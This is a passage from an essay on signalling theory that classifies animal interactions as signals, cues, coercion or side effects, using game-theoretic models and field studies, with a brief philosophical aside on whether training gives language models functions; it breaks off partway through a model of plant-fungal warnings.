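# Communication, manipulation and cue-reading: how signalling theory classifies them in animals and artificial agents

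## Senders, receivers and what shapes their behaviour

Signalling theory studies how one agent changes another's behaviour through calls, displays, gestures, scents, words and other signals. Biologists, economists and philosophers developed it mostly separately, and people who study robots and language models have since borrowed it. Animals constantly affect one another, but only some of this is communication, and much of the theory concerns how to classify it.

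Siberian jays often call when they see a hawk attacking, and nearby jays dive for cover. Griesser (2013), in *Do warning calls boost survival of signal recipients?*, sent a life-sized wooden goshawk at feeders in northern Sweden where a breeding jay was eating beside a non-breeding member of its group. Of 33 breeders, 24 called, and warned birds reacted in 46% less time than unwarned ones. By spring, 19 of 23 warned birds were still alive, against 2 of 5 unwarned ones (another part of the paper puts the groups at 21 and 7). These samples are very small, and the link to survival assumes that a breeder that calls at a wooden hawk also calls at real ones. The evidence for the quicker escape is stronger because Griesser filmed it.

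Male túngara frogs in Panama call at night to attract females, but fringe-lipped bats also use the calls to find and eat the frogs. In *Variation in sexual signals and defensive strategies elicits receiver-dependent shifts in attractiveness*, Leavell, Aparicio and colleagues (2025) played recorded calls through pairs of speakers to 32 female frogs and 5 bats. For each standard deviation increase in a speaker's call rate, the odds that a female would choose it were 2.6 times as high. Call rate also affected the bats' choices.

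In the last case, a stag shoves a rival backwards until the rival gives up the ground. Scarantino (2013), in *Animal communication as information-mediated influence*, repeats a contrast that the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs took from a colleague named Cullen. Telling a man "Go jump in the lake" is a signal, but pushing him in is not.

In each case one animal changes what another does, but most biologists would say that only the two jays communicated. It is hard to say why. Information doesn't distinguish the jays from the other cases, since the bat learns where the frog is just as the jay learns that there is a hawk. Benefit to the actor doesn't either, since the stag that shoves wins the ground. Dawkins and Krebs thought that a signaller uses the other animal's muscles in place of its own. A male cricket, for example, sings and the female walks to his burrow, so he doesn't have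 to move her himself. This criterion excludes the stag's shove but not the case of the bat and the frog, because the bat also arrives under its own power.

Signalling theory usually classifies an interaction by how each side's behaviour came about. Jays give alarm calls partly because other jays respond, and other jays respond because the calls tend to occur when hawks are near, so the calls are signals. A frog's call is a signal to female frogs, but it is a cue to a bat, which uses the call even though nothing shaped it for bats. Pushing a rival away is coercion, because it works whether or not anything has shaped the rival to respond to it.

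### Function

Saying that behaviour was shaped "for" an effect seems to imply a purpose, so biologists need a way to explain the phrase without assuming that jays intend anything. Most use the selected-effect account, which defines a trait's function as the effect that explains why selection kept it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a throbbing sound. Selection favoured hearts because they pumped, so pumping explains why there are hearts today, as *Function and Teleology* sets out. The throbbing does not explain why there are hearts, so it is not their function.

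It can be hard to work out which of a signal's effects explains why animals produce it. An alarm call might show a hawk that its prey has seen it, which can make an ambush hunter's attack less likely to succeed, or it might alert other prey. Looking at who is nearby when a bird calls helps to separate these explanations. Griesser reports that breeding jays call more readily beside their own offspring than beside unrelated immigrants. Kuspiel, Bebbington and Kingma found in *Social environment predicts alarm calling in Eurasian magpies* (2026) that alarm calling by wild magpies also varies with the social setting. If the calls served only to deter the predator, there would be little reason for them to depend on which birds are nearby.

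Anything with a function can fail to perform it. A heart fails when it stops pumping, and an alarm call fails in a similar way when there is no predator nearby. Correlations cannot fail like this, because if calls coincide with hawks 70% of the time, no single call makes that correlation false. Artiga (2024), in *Biological Information*, gives this as one reason many theorists explain the information in signals through functions and not through statistics alone.

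A drawback of this account is that functions and information depend entirely on the past. Artiga recalls the Swampman thought experiment, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on this account none of his states has a function or carries information of the relevant kind, which many philosophers find hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* contrasts this backward-looking approach with a forward-looking one, which analyses functions in terms of a trait's dispositions. Sorting signals from other influences requires explaining why the caller calls and why the listener listens, so the backward-looking approach has an advantage for that task.

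### Learning and training as sources of function

This kind of history need not involve genes. A rat that tries various things in a cage and gets food when it presses a lever will press the lever more. The food explains why the habit exists, much as pumping blood explains why the heart does. *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (Garson, 2016) includes such cases by defining a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its bearer's differential reproduction, or simply to its differential retention, within a population. Some defenders of the older theory reject the retention condition because they hold that only copies of earlier things can have functions.

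Requiring signals to have evolved genetically would be awkward for the study of communication. Maynard Smith and Harper's standard biological definition of a signal requires that both the act and the response evolved, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Communication* (2024) points out that a strict reading of it excludes the words and sentences of human languages. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats individual learning and social transmission as selective processes in their own right and suggests that biologists could revise the definition to include learned signals. Artiga, in *Signals Are Minimal Causes*, also thinks that learning can probably ground functions.

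It is less settled whether training a neural network belongs on the list. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes up the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that natural selection, contribution to a system's own persistence, and learning from feedback can each act as a stabilising process. Training looks like learning from feedback. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) calls one difference from natural selection crucial: mutations are random, while training adjusts a network's weights to reduce error. This difference seems less serious than it sounds, because on the selected-effect account it matters that a disposition exists because of what it did. A disposition that training installed because it lowered error meets that condition, whether or not the changes that produced it were random.

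It is harder to say which function training gives a model. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of a text, and it is not obvious that this gives it the function of informing anyone about the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) raises this doubt and suggests that later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, may provide functions that do involve the world.

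### The sender-receiver game

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis supplied the simplest model of two behaviours that fit each other in this way. His example was Paul Revere's lantern code. The sexton of a Boston church can see whether the British are coming by land or by sea, but only Revere can prepare the defences, and he cannot see the army. The sexton hangs one lantern for land and two for sea.

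Planer and Godfrey-Smith, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, describe the general form of a sender-receiver model. The world is in one of several states, which neither player controls. The sender sees the state and produces a message according to a sender's strategy, a rule that assigns messages to states. The receiver sees only the message and acts according to a receiver's strategy, a rule that assigns acts to messages. Together, the two rules assign acts to states, and each combination of act and state produces a payoff for each player.

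An imaginary bird has two predators, hawks and martens, which are equally likely to appear. The sender can whistle or rattle. The receiver can dive into cover, which works against hawks, or fly up, which works against martens. In each cell below, the first number is the sender's payoff and the second is the receiver's.

| Receiver's act | Hawk | Marten |
|---|---|---|
| Dive into cover | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
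| Fly up | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The table leaves out the calls because payoffs depend only on the predator and the escape. Choosing a whistle over a rattle affects either side's payoff only by changing what the receiver does. Game theorists call this cheap talk. Real alarm calls can also lower the caller's payoff directly, for instance by leading the predator to the caller.

Each player has four possible strategies. The next table gives the average payoff for every pairing, with one number per cell because the two birds always get the same payoff.

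| Sender's strategy | Dive at whistle, fly up at rattle | Fly up at whistle, dive at rattle | Always dive | Always fly up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistle for hawk, rattle for marten | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Rattle for hawk, whistle for marten | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always whistle | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always rattle | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the table, the sender chooses the row and the receiver chooses the column. The two cells with a 1 are equilibria, and Lewis called such pairs signalling systems. It doesn't matter which call goes with which predator as long as the sender's and receiver's rules match, which is why Lewis considered meaning conventional.

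Four more equilibria are in the bottom right corner. Suppose the sender always whistles and the receiver always dives. The call never varies, so the receiver gains nothing by attending to it. Since the receiver ignores the call, varying it wouldn't help the sender either. This is pooling, in which the sender uses the same message for every state. The pair escapes half the time, and neither bird can improve on that unless the other also changes its behaviour.

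Mutual information puts a number on the difference between these outcomes. It measures how much, on average, knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Between states *s* and acts *a* it is

I(S; A) = Σ p(s, a) log₂ [ p(s, a) / (p(s) p(a)) ]

where the sum runs over every combination of state and act that occurs. In a signalling system, hawk goes with diving half the time and marten with flying up the other half. Each state and each act has probability ½, so each of the two terms is ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½, and the total is 1 bit, enough to settle one choice between two equally likely options. Under pooling the receiver always dives. Hawk-and-dive has probability ½, and so does marten-and-dive, but diving now has probability 1. Each term is ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ½) = 0, and so is the total. Someone watching only the receiver could work out the predator every time in the first case and could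 do no better than guess in the second.

The mutual information between states and acts measures how closely acts track states, but not whether the tracking benefits anyone. If the sender whistles for hawks and the receiver flies up at whistles and dives at rattles, every escape is the wrong one, yet the mutual information is still 1 bit. Only the payoffs show that this pair of strategies is harmful, and the pair is not an equilibrium.

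With more states, there are outcomes in between. In a three-state example from Planer and Godfrey-Smith, the first act gives both players a payoff of 5 in the first state and 0 otherwise, the third act does the same for the third state, and the second act gives them 2 in the second state and 1 in the others. If the states are equally likely, a full signalling system gives each player 4 on average. If the sender instead uses one signal for the first state and another for both of the other states, the receiver's best response to the second signal is the third act, and each player averages about 3.3. This is partial pooling, and it too can be a Nash equilibrium.

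### From rational players to selection

Lewis assumed that his players were rational and knew a good deal about each other, which fits people better than birds. Brian Skyrms dropped both assumptions in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe the change as assessing strategies by their actual effects rather than by anyone's preferences. Birds inherit their rules, and those with more successful rules leave more offspring, so a signalling system can spread without any bird understanding it. Skyrms then observed that any process that keeps successful dispositions and drops unsuccessful ones will have some of the same dynamics. Planer and Godfrey-Smith list four such processes in rough order of how much thinking they require: biological evolution, reinforcement learning, imitation of the successful, and rational choice.

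In a simple model of reinforcement, each bird gives every option a starting weight of 1 and chooses options in proportion to their weights. After a successful escape, each bird adds 1 to the weight of the option it chose. Suppose a hawk comes, the sender happens to whistle, the receiver happens to dive, and the escape succeeds. The sender will now whistle at a hawk with probability ⅔, and the receiver will dive at a whistle with the same probability. If a marten comes next, the receiver will fly up with probability ⅓ if the sender whistles and ½ if it rattles. Because of the first chance success, rattling at martens therefore works more often than whistling and its weight tends to grow faster, so both calls begin to acquire fixed meanings.

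Evolutionary models show the same push away from pooling. Artiga reports that with two states, two signals, two acts and players who want the same thing, the signalling systems are the only attractors, so pairs that start with other strategies tend to approach one of them. Pooling is an equilibrium in this case, but it is easily disrupted. When hawks and martens are equally common, if senders rattle even slightly more at martens, receivers do better by flying up when they hear a rattle, which in turn rewards senders for rattling more at martens.

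Simon Huttegger showed that the outcome can change when the predators are not equally common. If nine in ten are hawks, a bird that always dives escapes 90% of the time, and flying up at a rattle is better only if senders are more than nine times as likely to rattle at a marten as at a hawk. A small tendency to rattle more at martens therefore no longer brings any benefit, and a population can settle into pooling and stay there. Signalling is not guaranteed, even between players with identical interests.

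Where a sender and a receiver shape each other's behaviour, the rule each follows is part of the explanation of the other's. Planer and Godfrey-Smith take this mutual shaping to be the core of communication, and warn that people, being used to words and maps, readily see senders and receivers where only part of the structure exists. For example, a bat's hunting does not explain why a frog calls at all, even though the two can look like a receiver and a sender.

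The hawk-and-marten birds also have complete common interest, which means, informally, that sender and receiver prefer the same acts in the same states. Lewis required only that they mostly agree about what the receiver should do, not that their payoffs be equal. If the sender instead gained whenever the receiver dived, whatever the predator, perhaps because a bird in the bushes leaves food behind, the two would still agree about hawks but not about martens. A sender with a call that makes others dive would then have a reason to use it for martens as well.

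## How signals, cues and coercion are told apart

Biologists usually separate signals from other influences with a definition from *Animal Signals* (2003), a book by the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith and the behavioural ecologist David Harper. They define a signal as an act or structure that "alters the behaviour of other organisms", "evolved because of that effect", and is effective "because the receiver's response has also evolved". The word "structure" extends the definition beyond behaviour to features such as a peacock's tail.

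Each condition in the definition of a signal excludes a counterexample. *John Maynard Smith's notion of animal signals* (Stegmann, 2005) traces the definition back to 1978, when Dawkins and Krebs counted as signals those acts or structures that change another animal's behaviour to the actor's benefit. The benefit condition excludes a camouflaged insect's leg movement that leads a nearby bird to eat it, which few people would call a signal to the bird. But a hare that outruns a fox clearly benefits from making the fox give up. To exclude the hare, Maynard Smith and Harper required in 1995 that a signal must have evolved because it changes behaviour. As Scarantino points out, a hare's speed would be just as useful if the fox kept running and never caught up, whereas an alarm call would be useless if neither jays nor hawks reacted to it.

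The 1995 definition seemed to include the pushing in stags' fights, since pushing presumably evolved because it makes rivals give ground. Maynard Smith and Harper added the condition about the receiver's response in 2003 to exclude it. A roar makes a rival retreat only if the rival hears it and responds to it, whereas a stag that pushes only needs to be stronger.

Scarantino shows that this condition has two readings and that Maynard Smith and Harper used both. On the loose reading, the response must have evolved, but it could have evolved for any reason. They used this reading when they counted the roar as a signal because the rival's retreat depends on evolved features of its brain and senses. They also denied that camouflage is a signal, because a predator cannot evolve a response to something it doesn't detect. Yet a bird that overlooks a stick insect is using its evolved brain and eyes,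 so the loose reading would count camouflage as a signal. Excluding camouflage requires the strict reading, on which the response must have evolved as a response to that particular act or structure.

In 2008 Thom Scott-Phillips, who studies the evolution of communication, wrote the strict reading into the definition of a signal. *Putting information back into biological communication* (Carazo and Font, 2010) quotes his version, in which a signal works because the response "has evolved to be affected by the act or structure". Under this definition, the act and the response each exist because of the other.

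### Four combinations

The act and the response can each meet or fail their own condition, which gives four combinations. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, reproduces Scott-Phillips's table, which covers three of them: signals, cues and coercion. The fourth is a mere side effect, where neither the act nor the response was shaped for the interaction.

| | Response shaped to the act | Response not shaped to the act |
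|---|---|---|
| **Act shaped for its effect on the receiver** | Signal | Coercion |
| **Act not shaped for that effect** | Cue | Side effect |

Scott-Phillips had natural selection in mind, but the same table works if learning did the shaping. Here is how it sorts some examples.

| Act or structure | Response | Act shaped for this effect? | Response shaped to this act? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
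| Jay's alarm call | Other jays dive for cover | Yes | Yes | Signal |
| Male túngara frog's call | Female frog approaches | Yes | Yes | Signal |
| Male túngara frog's call | Bat attacks | No | Yes | Cue |
| Rustling of a foraging mouse | Owl strikes | No | Yes | Cue |
| Stag's push | Rival slides backwards | Yes | No | Coercion |
| Stick insect's disguise | Bird passes it by | Yes | No | Coercion |
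| Anglerfish's worm-like lure | Small fish swims up to bite it | Yes | No | Coercion |
| Person's reading lamp | Moths circle it | No | No | Side effect |

The word "coercion" suits a push better than a disguise, since a stick insect doesn't force a bird to do anything. The lure doesn't use force either. It works by sensory exploitation, triggering a response that the receiver already had for other reasons. A contribution to the *'Speaking Our Minds' Book Club*, an online discussion of a later book by Scott-Phillips, instead uses the word "manipulation" where the influence works through the receiver's mind. It also argues that the table makes the two sides look more alike than they are. An animal benefits from reacting to its surroundings whether or not anything in them evolved to affect it, but an act that evolved to affect others is useful only if others can already react. This seems right,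 and it means that cues are by far the most common of the four, since almost anything an animal perceives could be one.

The túngara frog's call appears twice because the table classifies an act together with a particular response, so the same call can be a signal in relation to one response and a cue in relation to another.

Different features of one sound can also belong to different classes. Rattlesnakes probably evolved their rattle to warn predators that they are venomous, which makes rattling a signal. Stegmann (2013), in *A primer on information and influence in animal communication*, describes how California ground squirrels also use the rattle to judge how dangerous a snake is. Warm snakes click faster than cold ones, and large snakes rattle at a different pitch from small ones. Warm snakes are more agile and so more dangerous, and in a playback experiment squirrels flagged their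 tails more at the rattles of warm snakes than at those of cold ones. The faster clicking didn't evolve to tell squirrels the snake's temperature, so the click rate is a cue even though the rattle is a signal.

The molecules bacteria use in quorum sensing may fall into all three classes. Bacteria release these molecules and respond to their concentration, which rises as the population gets denser. The molecules may be signals where this benefits both the cells that release them and the cells that respond. But other species can also respond to them, and *Evolutionary theory of bacterial quorum sensing* argues that in many of these cases the molecules are probably cues, or a way for one species to coerce another.

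The push is harder to classify than the table suggests. Stegmann doubts that the lack of an evolved response is what disqualifies it as a signal. Sliding backwards happens to the loser and isn't something it does, so the push hasn't changed its behaviour. If the loser later turns and leaves, its behaviour has changed, but leaving is probably an evolved response to a fight that is going badly. Scarantino goes further and supposes that selection favours stags that treat a push as evidence of a rival's strength and avoid that rival afterwards, and that pushing evolved partly because it has this result. If so, a push is a signal even on the strict reading.

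Classifying the two effects separately removes much of the difficulty. A shove moves the rival by force, which is coercion. It also reveals how strong the pusher is, and a rival that has evolved to use this evidence is reading a cue. The shove is also a signal only if stags push as they do partly because rivals draw conclusions from it. Pushing harder than needed to win the ground might be evidence of this. Scarantino's supposition is reasonable, but it needs such evidence. Billings and Blumstein (2019), in *Communication*, leave open whether a push in a contest between males is a signal.

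### Rival definitions

Some definitions require much less than Scott-Phillips's. In *Sociobiology* (1975), the biologist Edward O. Wilson counted an action as communication if it changes the probable behaviour of another organism in a way that is adaptive for one or both of them. An owl gains from hearing a mouse, and a stag gains from shoving a rival, so both count as communication on Wilson's definition. The definition is simple to apply, but it puts the owl and the mouse in the same category as two jays, and the difference between those cases was what needed explaining.

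Another approach defines communication as the transfer of information. The broadest versions have the same problem as Wilson's definition. The ethologist W. John Smith, for example, counted any sharing of information between entities, which would include the mouse's rustling. Daniel Otte's narrower 1974 definition excludes the rustling by requiring that selection shaped or maintained the signal because it conveys information.

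Scarantino combines information with influence. For him a signal is specialised for influencing receivers by carrying information to them, and one thing carries information about another if it changes its probability. A common measure is the difference

d = P(Y given X) − P(Y)

where X is the signal and Y is what it carries information about. In his example, a female bird starts out thinking a male as likely to be healthy as not. After his mating call the probability is 0.9, so d is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A push may carry information about strength too, but Scarantino argues that it is specialised for moving the rival, and the information is a by-product. He excludes mutual grooming in the same way. Grooming encourages the other animal to return the favour, and each animal's response may well have evolved, but it works by providing a benefit.

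Carazo and Font also include information in the definition, but they tie it to the receiver's fitness. Their "functional information" is any feature of the sender or the environment that correlates with the signal and explains why the response to it evolved or persists. A hawk's presence would be the functional information in a jay's call. They claim an advantage for their definition, that it covers male ornaments that appeal to a preference females already had, if following the preference benefits the females. Scott-Phillips's wording excludes these ornaments because the preference didn't evolve as a response to them.

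Other definitions require a signal to benefit both parties. The textbook authors Jack Bradbury and Sandra Vehrencamp wrote in 1998 that a signal provides information the receiver uses to choose an action that benefits both animals, and in 2011 that signals are to the net benefit of both. *Animal signals*, by Laidre and Johnstone, likewise requires that the consequences be positive on average for each. A jay's call would therefore still be a signal even if it once attracted a hawk's attention and the jay died.

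These definitions differ on the anglerfish's lure. Wilson's includes it because the anglerfish gets a meal. Scarantino's also includes it, because most worm-like objects in the water are worms, so seeing one makes it more likely that a worm is there, and the lure exploits this. Requiring benefit to both parties excludes the lure, since a small fish never gains by biting one. Scott-Phillips's definition excludes it because fish evolved to approach worms, not lures. Maynard Smith and Harper's includes it only on the loose reading.

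The lure is better left among the cases of coercion, because the table is designed to distinguish one-way dependence from the mutual dependence found in jays. The lure would lose its use if small fish stopped biting at worms, but small fish would go on biting at worms if every anglerfish vanished. The lure still works more like a call than a shove, since it acts through the other animal's senses and uses that animal's own muscles. It is therefore better to add that some coercion works by force and some through the senses.

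Requiring benefit to both parties usually gives the same classification as the table, because selection tends to remove either side's part in an exchange if that side does badly out of it for long enough. The classifications can differ when conditions change. If hawks disappeared from an island, jays there might go on calling and diving for many generations without gaining anything by it. Their calls would still be signals according to the table, because the calling and the diving evolved together, but they would no longer benefit anyone.

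### Saliva, pollen and tools

The definitions so far may also be too broad. Artiga discusses three things that seem to meet the conditions for a signal, but that biologists don't treat as signals.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny gives the example of saliva. Salivary glands evolved to release saliva when food is present, and the digestive system works properly only if saliva and food occur together. If the glands are a sender and the stomach is a receiver, saliva looks like a signal that means "food".

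Wind-borne pollen involves two separate organisms. Plants that rely on the wind have evolved small, light pollen grains and release them at a suitable time of year, and the plants that receive the pollen have evolved to respond by making seeds. So the sender's act and the receiver's response seem adapted to each other. This case is awkward because many biologists call a very similar process in plants communication. When insects attack them, many plants release volatile compounds into the air, and neighbours that pick these up strengthen their own defences.

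A chimpanzee mother sometimes hands her offspring the stick she has been using to fish for termites, and the offspring then uses it at the termite mound. Handing over the stick is hardly a signal that means "termites here", even though it affects what the offspring does and works only where there are termites.

To solve this, Artiga adds that signals must be *minimal causes*. A signal triggers a response but is only a small part of what brings it about, and the benefit of responding comes mainly from what the signal stands for, not from the signal itself. A jay benefits from fleeing when it hears an alarm call because a hawk is present, and the sound itself does nothing to protect it. Artiga finds it hard to define minimal causes completely, but gives two conditions they must meet.

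The first condition is that a signal causes the response. Artiga borrows the philosopher James Woodward's account, on which one thing causes another if, in some circumstances, changing the first and nothing else would change the second or its probability. The second condition is that a signal is not an *enabling cause*, which is something that makes the receiver able to respond. Being able to do something means having a complete or nearly complete mechanism for doing it. A plant cell without chloroplasts can't photosynthesise, so inserting a chloroplast would be an enabling cause of photosynthesis. Artiga doesn't discuss turning on a light next to a cell that already has chloroplasts. The light starts photosynthesis but also supplies the energy for it, so whether it is an enabling cause depends on what counts as part of the mechanism.

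Pollen fails the second condition because it carries genes that the receiving plant needs to make a viable seed. The volatile compounds meet it, because the neighbouring plant already has its defences and the compounds only switch them on. This distinction matches how biologists already classify the two.

The stick is a less clear case. Artiga holds that a young chimpanzee can't fish for termites without the tool, so handing it over enables the response. But the youngster already has hands and may be sitting among suitable twigs, in which case the gift only makes fishing easier or quicker to start. Artiga's partial answer is that ability comes in degrees and should be judged by the situation in which the behaviour evolved or became established, not by what is available today. If youngsters usually couldn't find or make a good tool themselves, the gift of one was an enabling cause.

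Saliva is the weakest of the three examples. Artiga counts it as part of the mechanism of digestion because it contains enzymes that help to digest starch and fat. But the pancreas also produces an enzyme that digests starch, and the mechanism can be nearly complete without saliva. Artiga also mentions a reviewer's simpler objection that the mouth and stomach may not have the function of responding to saliva. If they don't, the original definition of a signal already excludes saliva without an extra condition.

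The ban on enabling causes also fails to exclude some coercion. A stag that loses a shoving match was able to walk away before its rival pushed it, so the push did not enable it to leave. To exclude the push, Artiga would have to rely on the broader idea that a signal's physical properties should not explain the response. Researchers sometimes test for something like this by playing one call to monkeys until they stop reacting. They then play either a call that sounds similar but goes with different events, or one that sounds different but goes with the same events. If the monkeys also ignore the different-sounding call, their reaction depends more on what the call goes with than on how it sounds.

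But this broader idea casts doubt on cases that nearly everyone accepts as signals. Male túngara frogs add low "chucks" to their calls, which strongly stimulate an organ in the female's inner ear that existed before the chucks evolved. A deer's deep roar works as a sign of size partly because small deer can't easily produce one. In both cases the physical properties of the sound help explain the response. Artiga accepts that being a signal is a matter of degree and that such cases can be less typical. The added condition is therefore useful where one organism gives another some of the materials it needs, as with pollen, but it doesn't sharply separate signals from non-signals.

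### What an observer needs to know

Watching two animals interact is rarely enough to classify what they do. A chapter in *How Animals Communicate* proposes comparing a situation in which an animal gives a supposed signal with one in which it doesn't, everything else being equal. If the other animal behaves differently, communication has occurred. Playback experiments are a good way to make this comparison. In 1980, Robert Seyfarth and his colleagues played recordings of vervet monkeys' alarm calls to other vervets, which reacted as they would to the corresponding predator. No predators were around, so the monkeys couldn't have been reacting to the predator itself.

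However, an owl would pass the same test if someone played it the sound of a rustling mouse. The experiment shows that a sound causes a response, which is true of both signals and cues, but it gives little evidence about why the sound or the response exists.

Laidre and Johnstone list four things to measure. For a hermit crab that raises its claw at a rival, a researcher would describe the movement precisely, check that it goes with a readiness to attack, measure how much more likely the rival is to flee after seeing it, and find out how such encounters affect the reproductive success of both crabs. Laidre and Johnstone think the last step is perhaps the most difficult, and it measures only present benefits, which can mislead. In an example from Carazo and Font, female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the flashes of other species to attract males and eat them, but a male may get away unharmed.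 The imitation would still be a lure even if most males escaped, because it evolved to attract prey.

Evidence about an act's evolutionary history is usually indirect. An act may have evolved to influence others if it changes with the audience, as the jays' calls did, or if it involves an elaborate feature with no other apparent use. To learn about the receiver's response, researchers can test related species that have never encountered the act. Laidre and Johnstone report that the túngara frog's chuck attracts females even in species whose males never evolved it. The attraction is therefore probably older than the chuck and first existed for some other reason.

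Researchers can also easily mistake a shared trait for one that selection shaped for communication. The gestures of chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans overlap extensively. Palazzolo (2026), in *What is Animal Communication?*, cites recent work suggesting that some of this overlap may come from similar bodies and minds rather than from evolved signals inherited from a common ancestor. Scarantino complains that researchers assume signals are adaptations but rarely provide compelling evidence of the selection that produced them. Many familiar classifications, including some in the table above, are therefore well-supported guesses about the past.

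Computer simulations avoid this problem because researchers can watch the whole history. Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, put agents, each with a light, on a grid with randomly placed food. They scored the act by multiplying an agent's tendency to use its light by how closely the light depended on food, and the response by multiplying its tendency to move by how strongly it headed for lights. They counted the agents as communicating if both scores were close to 1. When every tendency started at zero, communication never emerged in 500 runs of 1,000 generations, although it would have helped the agents find food.

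In other runs, the researchers made every agent head for lights from the beginning. The response then scored 1 before any selection had taken place, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether selection produced the behaviour. A similar problem arises with the act in a simulation described in *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*. The timing and length of agents' visits to their nest were at first a cue, which helped others find food without having evolved to do so. Selection later shaped them because of this effect, which made them a signal. Someone who saw only one visit might not be able to tell which it was.

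## Cue-reading and how cues become signals

A mosquito looking for a mammal to bite flies upwind when it detects carbon dioxide. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* (Scott, Kiers and West, 2025) uses this as an example of a cue. Flying towards the gas benefits the mosquito as long as it finds blood more often than it would by searching without the gas, and by enough to outweigh the effort. This is true whether the mammal gains or loses.

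Selection on the mammal does affect whether the cue lasts. A mammal would be better off attracting fewer mosquitoes, but it can't stop breathing out carbon dioxide. A mouse could rustle less by foraging more slowly, but then it would find less food. A cue that harms its producer can therefore stay reliable if changing it would harm the producer more. A cue can also stay reliable because the response makes no difference to the producer, so selection doesn't act on the cue's effect.

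Newly hatched warty birch caterpillars defend small territories on leaves. *Tiny caterpillars assess threats by the footsteps of their enemies* (2026) describes how they detect intruders by the vibrations of their steps. The caterpillars respond differently to other caterpillars than to ladybirds, which eat them. A ladybird would presumably benefit from going unnoticed, but it can't walk across a leaf without shaking it.

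Plants seem to use cues too. *Växter känner av skador på grannars rötter* (2026), a news article from the Swedish agricultural university SLU, describes Julie Ducla's doctoral research on thale cress. When Ducla damaged a single cell in one plant's root with a laser, the root of the plant beside it reacted within a second. Healthy plants also steered their roots away from damaged ones. This looks like cue-reading, since a wounded cell could easily affect its surroundings without having evolved to warn other plants. Showing that it is a cue would also require evidence that the wounded plant hasn't evolved to release anything for its effect on neighbours.

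### Eavesdropping

Biologists call it eavesdropping when a receiver uses a signal that evolved to affect someone else, as the bat does with the túngara frog's call. A rustling mouse would lose nothing by being silent if it could find food just as quickly, but a male frog that stopped calling to escape the bats would also fail to attract females.

Eavesdroppers can change how animals signal. Laidre and Johnstone describe a range from quiet signals for one nearby receiver to loud ones that reach a large audience, and list the risk of interception as one factor in where a signal falls in this range.

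The warty birch caterpillars may be responding to this risk. When another caterpillar approaches, the resident drums and scrapes on the leaf, much faster once the intruder enters its territory. When a ladybird approaches, the resident stops. Silence might help it hide. A simpler explanation is that signalling to a ladybird achieves little, since most ladybirds kept coming or stayed where they were when caterpillars signalled at them. That would be true even if ladybirds can't use the vibrations to find prey. Testing whether ladybirds find noisy caterpillars more easily than quiet ones would help to separate the two explanations.

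### Calls and movements in groups

Animals that live in groups often have both signals and cues available. In *The relative contribution of acoustic signals versus movement cues in group coordination* (2024), Liao, Magrath and colleagues reviewed research on birds and mammals and proposed a rough pattern in which calls mostly determine when a group acts and what it does, while movement cues mostly determine where it goes.

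African wild dogs make a sneezing sound before a resting pack moves off. Meerkats give calls that make the group travel faster, but researchers haven't found that they change its direction. Olive baboons choose a direction by walking. Some walk a short way in the direction they want to go, and the others tend to follow whichever direction the most baboons have tried.

Liao and colleagues give three reasons for this pattern. First, calls drown each other out, and bottlenose dolphins whistle less often in groups of more than 15. A starling avoids the equivalent problem because it attends to only about eight neighbours, however large the flock is. Second, calls seem poor at conveying direction. A vervet monkey's eagle alarm makes other monkeys look up, but there is no evidence that any animal's call can specify left or right. Third, an animal that walks to the left has already shown the others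 where it wants to go.

The remaining reason comes from Weber's law, under which animals compare amounts by proportion, so a difference of two is easier to notice between one and three than between five and seven. Liao and colleagues argue that this limits hearing more than sight. More jackdaws join in mobbing a predator when they hear three callers than when they hear one, but five callers attract no more jackdaws than three do. Jungle crows, by contrast, pick the larger of two quantities they can see even when choosing between five and seven. This comparison is weak evidence for a difference between hearing and sight, because the species and the tasks also differ. Jackdaws may be able to tell five callers from three but not respond more strongly to five, since three companions may be enough to make mobbing safe.

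Cues can be ambiguous because animals move for many reasons. A bird that takes off from a flock may have seen a hawk or may be avoiding a quarrel. Liao and colleagues therefore expect birds to wait for several others to take off before they flee, whereas one specific alarm call can be enough. These cues also fail when animals can't see each other. Common starlings are more likely to give alarm calls in long grass than in short grass.

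Liao and colleagues classify the baboon's short walk as a cue. But the walk has begun to be a signal if baboons change how they set off partly because others follow, for instance by walking straighter or pausing to see who is coming.

### Plants that share a fungus

Mycorrhizal fungi grow on the roots of plants and trade nutrients such as phosphorus for carbon. Their threads can connect several plants, and in laboratory experiments these connections seem to let information about an attack spread. When caterpillars feed on one tomato plant, others on the same fungal network produce more defensive enzymes. Journalists have described forest trees as warning each other in this way.

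Scott and colleagues compared three explanations. The attacked plant might send a warning, its neighbours might pick up a cue, or the fungus might detect the attack and warn its other plants. They built a mathematical model of each to see whether natural selection would favour it.

In the first model, a very large population of plants lives in patches of *N* plants each. In some generations herbivores attack, starting with one random plant in every patch. The attack reduces that plant's fertility by *d*. It can then put an amount *x* into a warning, which costs it *cx*. Each neighbour responds with strength *y*, and its own loss is

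*sxy* + *d*(1 − *xy*)

where *s* is the cost of preparing its defences. With no warning, or no response, the neighbour loses *d*. With a full warning and a full response it loses only *s*. The model assumes that *s* is smaller than *d*, so a true warning is always worth acting on. The plants then produce seedlings in proportion to their fertility, *N* seedlings survive in each patch, and some of these move to other patches.

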